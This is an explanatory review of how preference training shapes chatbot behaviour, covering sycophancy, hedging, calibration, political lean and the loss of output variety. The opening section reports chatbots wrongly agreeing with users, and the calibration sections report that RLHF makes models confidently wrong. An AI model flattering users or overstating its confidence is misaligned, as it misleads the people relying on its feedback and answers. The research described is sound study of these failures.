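Newer models may do better, but raters still give developers some reason to reward kind feedback. When users made unverifiable claims about their own actions or work, the preferred answer leaned towards agreement by 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, it leaned very slightly away from agreement.

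*Mapping AI feedback under emotional prompts* reports that positive comments dominated whatever the tone of the request, but that negative requests drew much more criticism. A chatbot's feedback therefore partly reflects how the student asked. Its praise is weak evidence that a draft is good, and harsh criticism can be just as uninformative if the student asked for it.

A student can remove some of these cues by not saying who wrote the draft or whether they like it. Saying that disagreement is welcome may also help. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, wrongful agreement averaged 34.2% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed most open to it, though the two groups' messages may have differed in other ways. A chatbot that stores information about the student may wrongly agree more often. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user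 raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Asking a chatbot narrow questions is safer than asking it for a verdict. If a student asks whether the evidence in the third paragraph supports its claim, they can check the answer against the paragraph, but they can't check praise like "great analysis" that way. Overstatement deserves a separate check by a person. Mansfield and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's broad, enthusiastic claims resemble a common fault of inexperienced academic writers, so a chatbot with the same habit may fail to flag it.

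## Hedging and stated confidence

Researchers who count words of doubt find far fewer in ChatGPT's essays than in students' essays, even though chatbots have a reputation for hedging everything. Both can be true because "hedging" can mean several things. Asked whether a herbal tea helps with insomnia, a chatbot might hedge inside a sentence by writing that the tea "may help some people". It might add a disclaimer to the answer, such as "I'm not a doctor, so please talk to one". Or it might state its confidence in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number ("80%"). An answer can have plenty of one kind and none of the others, and the essay studies mostly count hedges inside sentences.

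### Words of doubt in essays

Jiang and Hyland (2026) report the most detailed counts, in *Taking a stance*. They compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. Besides hedges, they counted *boosters*, which strengthen a claim, and words that express an attitude or refer to the writer.

| Marker | Examples | Students, per 1,000 words | GPT-4, per 1,000 words |
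|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | *perhaps*, *could* | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | *clearly*, *must* | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers | *unfortunately* | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mentions | *I*, *me* | 3.20 | 0.08 |

Much of the gap in hedges comes from the word *would*, which accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of GPT-4's 543. Without it, the students used 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.2, so the students hedged about twice as often instead of nearly three times. An essay about banning boxing describes many hypothetical consequences, and the *would* in "a ban would cost jobs" does not obviously express doubt.

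GPT-4 and the students also differed in which other hedges they used. GPT-4 used *often* almost three times as frequently as the students did, and the word made up nearly a quarter of its hedges. The students wrote *perhaps*, *probably*, *maybe* or *in my opinion* 91 times, and GPT-4 did so five times. GPT-4 tended to qualify how common something is, and rarely how sure the writer was. This may partly explain chatbots' reputation for caution, since *often* and *may* make a page sound careful even if it has few hedges in total. An essay can also seem noncommittal without any hedges if it takes no side.

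GPT-4 used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the students did, so more of its claims were plain statements with no sign of how confident the writer was. It was not more emphatic than the students, since both used a little over two hedges for every booster.

Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Jiang and Hyland told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing and asked for a "persuasive writing style", which discourages expressions of doubt. The students' essays are also old, and some describe the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, as unfinished. The students may not be a good standard either, because they used far more of these markers than appear in published research articles. Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may overuse them.

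ChatGPT's essays also rarely address the reader. Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, counted questions, instructions, words like *we* and *you*, appeals to shared knowledge and personal asides. The students' essays had 16.99 of these per 1,000 words and GPT-4's had 5.40. The students' figure may be too low, because the paper gives both 499 and 799 as the number of times they mentioned the reader. The students' essays contained 134 questions and 91 asides, such as "(hopefully in the near future)", while GPT-4's contained 6 questions and no asides. The gap was smaller for appeals to shared knowledge, with 124 from the students and 93 from GPT-4. But GPT-4's appeals were almost all about what is common or traditional, while a third of the students' were phrases like *of course* and *obviously*.

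The two papers have identical word totals, so they appear to describe the same essays and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. A third paper by the same researchers, *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), also finds fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers in ChatGPT's essays than in those by British university students.

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. It compared 90 essays from an online forum, all by students who were not native speakers of English, with essays on the same topics by the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT. The students scored higher than both models on phrases such as "I think" and "in my opinion" (0.06, against 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.00 for GPT-4) and on modal verbs and related words (10.84, against 8.97 and 6.12).

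The modal scores are harder to interpret because the paper gives no unit and the students' essays were longer. If the scores are counts per essay, GPT-3.5 used slightly more modals per 1,000 words than the students did (36 against 32), and only GPT-4 used fewer (24). The category also includes words like *definitely*, which express certainty. In 2024, Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura compared essays by GPT-3.5 Turbo and learners of English, and likewise found more modals and more expressions like "I think" in the human essays.

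The clearest difference is in personal phrases such as "I think". *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared real answers from the BBC debate program *Question Time* with answers a language model wrote in the speakers' names. The real speakers used these phrases much more often than the model did, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they used modals such as *should* and *must*.

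These studies compare finished chatbots with people and include no base models, so they can't show that preference alignment removed the hedges. Jiang and Hyland attribute the gap to the way ChatGPT predicts likely next words, but base models also predict next words. The pattern may not hold for every model or every kind of hedge, since Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o uses words like *barely* and *nearly* more than people do, while Llama 3 uses them less.

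### Disclaimers around an answer

A chatbot can state every fact without hedging and still add a disclaimer. In "The maximum dose is four tablets a day. Please check with a pharmacist," the first sentence has no hedge, and the second does not indicate how likely the first is to be wrong. Counting *may* and *perhaps* would miss the disclaimer. Essays give a chatbot little reason to include disclaimers, so the essay studies provide almost no evidence on how often chatbots use them.

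Disclaimers can be useful even when they sound routine. In Han's Korean experiment, training a model to answer briefly also removed warnings that investors should see.

### What it means to be calibrated

Stated confidence is easier to evaluate, because researchers can compare it with how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers ten quiz questions, giving its confidence as 90% for five answers and 60% for the other five. Three answers in each group are right, so its accuracy is 60% in both. The chatbot is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first group and *calibrated* in the second, where its confidence matches its accuracy.

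Researchers often summarize these gaps as the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(5/10) × 30 + (5/10) × 0 = 15 percentage points

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the chatbot had said 60% for all ten questions, its calibration error would have been zero, because it got six right. But nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. To be useful, stated confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

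Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer, which users normally don't see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which aligned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### How doubt loses comparisons

Chatbots rarely express doubt unless prompted to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When prompted to include one, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that sounded doubtful.

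An answer can sound confident without any expression of certainty. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw a difficult question about a capital city and only the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to trust the answer or look it up. They trusted openings like "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and plain ones like "The answer is" almost as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The essay studies didn't test how readers react, but this result suggests that GPT-4's plain statements may sound confident even without words like *clearly* or *undoubtedly*.

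Overconfidence can also harm people's decisions after the AI has stopped being overconfident. In an interactive version of the task, people got feedback after each of 50 questions. One group, which saw five confidently wrong answers among the first 20, made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI was well calibrated by then. A group whose AI had been too doubtful at first recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result is a reason to treat overconfidence as worse than excessive caution.

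Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the habit by comparing three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a fine-tuned model and one trained with RLHF. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because it places the change after supervised fine-tuning, although OpenAI may also have changed other things between those models.

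The team then tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. The raters' own preferences were much weaker. Across the reward model's training datasets, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Raters picked doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones and showed no preference for expressions of certainty. If that means they chose 91 doubtful texts for every 100 plain ones, the split is 52.4 to 47.6, the same as in Juzek and Ward's word experiment, so training could amplify it just as strongly.

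But the raters may have been objecting to errors rather than doubt, since the doubtful answers in the quiz were also wrong more often. A rater who only wanted correct answers would therefore tend to choose confident ones, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward the confident tone.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared identical answers that differed only in stated confidence. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as worse. Preference datasets seldom include such scores, so the models had probably learned a more general bias toward confidence. The comparison isolates a bias in the reward models but doesn't show that raters share it.

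Leng and colleagues also asked models from two open families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. In both families, the scores covered a wider range before the training and were mostly high after it. Since the models had already been fine-tuned before preference training, this is good evidence that preference training itself raised stated confidence.

A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. Leng and colleagues summarize ordinary RLHF as harming calibration, but their results are mixed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3's calibration error fell from 9.3 to 6.8 points after RLHF, while Mistral's rose slightly, from 9.5 to 9.7. Llama's accuracy also rose, from 87.3% to 91.1%. A model that always claims to be 95% sure becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 95%, even though its confidence doesn't vary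 with the question.

### Confidence at each training stage

Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as early evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its calibration is mainly of historical interest.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five pairs of base and aligned models 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%. Confidently wrong answers were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but when given a bare question instead, the aligned models still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

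The team also tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The percentages in the middle columns are shares of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
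| Checkable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The rise in confident errors from 63 to 852 overstates the change, because the model had also become confident about far more answers, most of them right. The last column is more informative. Answers with a probability of at least 95% should be wrong no more than 5% of the time, and only the base model met that standard.

Preference alignment is only part of the cause of confident errors. These errors rose most during DPO (by 363), but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled them, and training on checkable answers added 231 more. This partly conflicts with a 2026 analysis by Xie and colleagues, which, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibration and that reward-based methods, including DPO, cause overconfidence.

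A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues makes DPO's role look even smaller. They trained a Mistral model on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass through the data barely raised the share of confidently wrong answers, from 7.25% to 7.32%, but eight passes raised it to 10.82%. When they used a version of DPO that limits how far training can push apart the chosen and rejected answers, the share after eight passes was 7.00%.

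The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues report 38 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model in one table and 63 in another, and their tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. The steady rise across the Tülu 3 stages is more believable because a separate measure, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, fell at every stage.

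Token probabilities matter most for software that uses them to flag doubtful answers. A chatbot user sees only the wording, which may not indicate whether an answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on judging a writer's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgment was right or misleading. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so a high percentage mostly reflected which model had answered. This is one narrow task, and stated confidence may be more useful in subjects where the models know more.

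### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Developers can also use preference training to improve calibration. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, average is a running average of recent rewards, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a good answer's reward of 2 rises to 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and falls to 1.2 when it states 10%. A poor answer's reward of 0 falls to −0.8 at 90% confidence and rises to 0.8 at 10%. On SciQ, this method cut Llama 3's calibration error to 3.2 points, compared with 6.8 for ordinary RLHF, with almost the same accuracy.

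The method avoids the expense of an answer key, but it inherits any errors in how the reward model scores answers. The formula also encourages overconfidence. If an answer is likely to score above average, the model's expected reward is always highest when it claims 100% confidence, even if 70% would be accurate.

A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by making the honest probability the best one to state. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 70%, its average penalty is

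0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Stating 100% confidence raises the average penalty to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. Someone has to know the right answer to apply this rule, so it suits quizzes and math better than open-ended advice.

*Position* (2026) applies the idea to a model's forecasts of its own accuracy. Before trying a question, the model estimates its chance of answering correctly, and a scoring rule compares that estimate with how often it succeeds over repeated attempts.

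*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that such training can work. A model trained to give justified confidence expressed low confidence in most of its remaining errors, without becoming worse at reasoning. The training seems to have improved how the model reported an existing signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the output to match that signal reduced calibration error in every model tested. Huang and colleagues used a different method and found no early warning of confident errors inside Mistral, so it is unclear how reliably such a signal can be found.

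Habitual overconfidence can also be hard to correct with reinforcement learning, which can only reward what a model tries. A model that almost always gives 95% confidence will rarely try 40%, even when that would be accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a round of supervised fine-tuning first. The model attempts questions, and the results are used to set confidence targets. Fine-tuning then teaches it a wider range of confidence levels without teaching it to copy its wrong reasoning. This improved calibration on 16 benchmarks with several kinds of reinforcement learning.

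These methods mostly train the confidence score a model attaches to an answer, not its ability to hedge well in prose. A chatbot that learns to assign 60% confidence to a doubtful date in a quiz may still state the same date without qualification in an essay.

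## Opinions and the range of ideas

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no agreed correct answer. Reasonable raters disagree, for example, about whether cities should ban cars from their centers, but preference training still requires a single score for each answer.

Suppose 100 raters compare two equally well-written answers to that question, and 60 choose the one in favor of a ban. If the model initially writes each answer half the time, the amplification formula gives 98% in favor after training with β = 0.1. If only 20% of its answers initially favored the ban, 94% would after training.

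In this example, the reward model correctly learned that the raters split 60–40. The minority view disappears because training then maximizes the score. Always giving the majority's answer is sensible for any single conversation. If users are divided like the raters, it pleases 60% of them, while giving each answer in proportion to its support pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The drawback is that, over millions of conversations, a view held by 40% of people almost never appears. The majority view is also that of the raters, who may not resemble the public.

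Raters could also prefer a third answer that sets out both sides. Training would amplify that preference in the same way, and the chatbot would become habitually neutral. The calculation therefore predicts that answers will be uniform, but not whether they will take a side or which side they will take.

Reward models also match people's judgments less well where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Leading reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely on answers that divided the raters and on answers rated about equally. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because chance accounts for more of the difference between average ratings when they are close together. But a reward model that gives different scores to two equally popular answers creates a preference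 that people don't have, and training can amplify it.

### Measuring political leaning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes an early and extreme case. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model now only of historical interest, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. No large group of people is that unanimous about a president. The model tended to express the dominant view of certain groups and leave out everyone else's, as the 60–40 calculation would predict.

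Researchers often measure a model's politics with a questionnaire, and the score depends heavily on how they ask. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. Chatterjee sampled 300 combinations of settings, including 14 languages and different framings, answer formats and option orders, and averaged the results. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores, so a single run of the test is weak evidence of a model's politics.

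Averaging across prompts gives a more stable estimate of a model's political lean, but researchers still have to choose which prompts to include. If a model leans left in one language and right in another, the average does not describe its lean in either language. Measuring a lean also does not identify its cause, which could be the pretraining text, the example answers or the raters.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with verified parliamentary records, then places the model and real parties on the same two-dimensional map. This is easier to interpret than a position on an abstract scale because readers already know the parties. However, votes are an imperfect guide to belief, since a party may oppose a motion it agrees with if a rival proposed it.

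Neither method shows how a chatbot treats its users. Suppose one person asks for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and another asks for one opposing it. An even-handed chatbot helps both equally well, however it would answer a questionnaire. It is not even-handed if it writes one persuasive essay and one full of caveats, or if it refuses only one of the requests. Refusals also make questionnaires harder to interpret, because the researcher must either drop the unanswered questions or force an answer, and a forced answer may not resemble anything the chatbot would normally write.

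Chatterjee's results are a reason to test such behavior directly. Telling a model to adopt a political role affected its output on other tasks, but the effects varied by task and dataset and did not simply follow from the role's position on the compass.

A chatbot that favors certain opinions can influence users even if they don't ask for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that using an opinionated assistant to write in an online discussion affected people's own opinions.

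### Arguing the other side on request

A one-sided default would matter less if users could easily get the other side by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model on one side of a disagreement weakens its ability to take the other. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They reserved all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

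After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models also favored the trained side when they answered in their own words.

As training continued, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing point of view. In multiple-choice tests, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in prose, but this ability also declined with more training.

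Few of these failures were refusals. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which of the two options matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognize which option expressed which value. This restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default opinion in place. A developer may therefore be able to keep a default and still let users override it.

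The team found the same two effects with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, so they are not specific to preference alignment. The experiment was deliberately extreme, with nearly all training runs using a unanimous signal on one value at a time. Commercial training mixes many aims, so it should narrow a model less.

Dierking and colleagues also propose setting the mix of opinions directly. The developer specifies how often each view should appear when a prompt doesn't call for a particular one, and training maximizes reward while keeping the model close to that mix. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one value and moved the mix on another closer to its target. But someone has to choose the target, and whether to represent two views equally or in proportion to public support is a political question.

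### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Aligned models also give a narrower range of answers to questions that don't involve opinions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the most detailed account of when this happens. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks: three in summarization, three in coding, four in reasoning, two in instruction following, one in story writing, and two that include contested or open-ended questions.

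Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the embeddings. Two summaries that both give snow as the reason for a late train should have similar embeddings even if they share few words. The table shows how much variety each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

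| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and then trained on a similar number of examples from a wider set of sources. This further fine-tuning restored some of the lost variety, moving the figure from −62 to −38, which suggests that fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's range.

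DPO reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. This could explain why earlier researchers attributed the loss to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found the steepest drop at DPO in storytelling, one that attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, and one that attributed it to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

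The comparison supports Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the data matters as well as the method, but it doesn't isolate the data's effect. Instruct and Think had different starting points for fine-tuning, and their preference pairs also differed. The two models ended with almost the same amount of variety. The researchers infer that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, while something else, perhaps the training objective, determines how much remains.

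The 93% for RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can leave most of a model's variety intact. But RL-Zero is a much weaker model. On grade-school math problems, its versions got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of its variety may have survived because its training changed the model less.

Other model families show a similar overall decline in variety, but the pattern across training stages differs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their answers were more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. The Tülu 3 poems also lost variety during both fine-tuning and DPO.

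Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the variety of OLMo 2's answers without using embeddings. They showed a base model several answers to one prompt and calculated how well it could predict the next, since repetitive answers are easier to predict. When they adjusted the measure to penalize incoherent text, variety fell at every training stage, including the final reinforcement learning stage, which slightly raised variety in Olmo 3 Think.

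When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer immediately, without written reasoning, its accuracy fell by as much as 32%, but its answers stayed just as similar on nearly every task. Stories became slightly more varied.

Counting different words would have missed most of the narrowing. In stories, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model may have repeated itself, which could explain part of the rise in the wording score. Karouzos and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A higher temperature would probably have made the base model's answers more varied and the drop in the meaning score larger.

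Answers to questions about values had some of the steepest losses in variety. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. A separate classifier checked whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. Think still produced contradictory answers, but the researchers could not tell whether these were different viewpoints or inconsistency. Instruct produced fewer contradictions, so its opinions seem to have converged as well as its wording.

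### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Losing variety can be an improvement. A base model that gives five different answers to an addition problem is more varied than a model that always gets it right, but the extra answers are wrong.

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate real narrowing from the variety lost by removing mistakes. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. As an invented example, suppose training lowers the first figure from 0.30 to 0.12 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. Variety would fall by 0.18 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, so about 56% of the drop would be real narrowing and the rest would come from removing mistakes.

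Real narrowing made up 83% of the drop in variety on instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another. Whether the lost variety was worth having therefore depends on the task.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, which is a simple way to catch errors. On the grade-school math problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. But on questions designed around popular misconceptions, the method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

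This method cannot separate good variety from bad in stories, because stories have no answer key. The best available substitute is a judgment of quality. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated stories by the aligned models, Think and Instruct, better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the aligned models' stories were 63% less varied in meaning. The base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the aligned models.

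Both results can be true because the judge compares one story from each model and never sees the whole set. A story about a lighthouse keeper can win every comparison, even if the model writes nearly the same story for every user. Preference training has the same limitation, since a rater who sees two answers to one prompt can't penalize a model for giving the same answer to a thousand other people. The 97% is also weaker evidence of literary quality than it seems, because the base model was never trained to follow requests and a model judge may favor the style that other models were trained to produce. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

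Alignment may reduce variety more in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base and aligned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They had each model write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and labeled features such as the main character's name, the place and the genre. The stories became more varied with size among the base models but less varied with size among the aligned ones.

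Springer and colleagues trace this lack of variety to supervised fine-tuning. The example answers teach a model how to reply, but they cover a limited range of subjects, and the model learns that range too. In their experiments, the models that fitted the examples most closely were the least varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit the data better, which would explain why they are less varied.

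They tested this explanation by labeling documents with their topic and other features during pretraining. Fine-tuning then taught the model how to write an answer for given labels but not which labels to choose. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter fine-tuned model and its base model. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning data can narrow a model's subjects without preference training, but it leaves open how much preference training adds to the narrowing, including through people's preference for familiar text.

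### Different chatbots, similar answers

Switching from a repetitive chatbot to a different one may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They compared embeddings of the answers using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

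Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, though models from the same developer are more likely to share training data.

Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated a stricter baseline from the original study's data. They paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because the answers share a topic, a language and a format.

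Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models are therefore two to three times as repetitive as the shared request alone would explain, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

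Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the study's best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. An early description of the result divided the answers into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many less common images. The two-group description was therefore poor, and correcting it makes the river look even more dominant. Time also produced unusually repetitive answers compared with the other 11 subjects the team tried.

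Nobody knows how this compares with people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human volunteers might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for the work of a poet known for startling images, or told the model to avoid what most language models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories at once increased variety without restoring the base model's range. These results qualify the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use cannot solve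 the problem alone. The only such change they tested was turning off the written reasoning.

The cause of the similarity between companies' models is still uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies share data suppliers or train on other models' output, but they tested neither explanation. The second is at least plausible because developers widely train on such output.

### Lighthouses and tidy plots

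This sameness is clearest in fiction, because a request for a story leaves almost everything open. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. The prompts were five versions of a bare request such as "Tell me a story". At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. *Lighthouse* appeared in 51.2%, *keeper* in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

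Gemini tended to use the name Elias, GPT the name Mara, and OLMo the name Elara. Claude used these names less often, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These habits don't come from imitating ordinary fiction. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. It was also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Even in the model's post-training data, only about 3,000 of the 78,958 stories (4%) contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

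Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in the stories users request. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper would then be among the safest stories left. This explanation fits the pre-modern villages full of bakers and clockmakers in the generated stories, but the researchers did not test it.

The rising percentages are suggestive, but they can't show that preference training caused the habit. Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen answer of each DPO pair. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, DPO would have done little to make lighthouses more likely. The 4% may also understate how common such stories were when the model had to invent its own characters, as it does after a bare request, because many of the post-training stories are fan fiction with given characters. Generating stories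 with OLMo 3 after each training stage would show when the names Elias and Elara began to appear.

Chatbot stories also resemble each other in how they are built. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 published short stories, had a model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model then recorded 304 features of every story, mostly about its plot, characters and structure.

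| Feature | Chatbots | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Main character's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| Main character is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Story names specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

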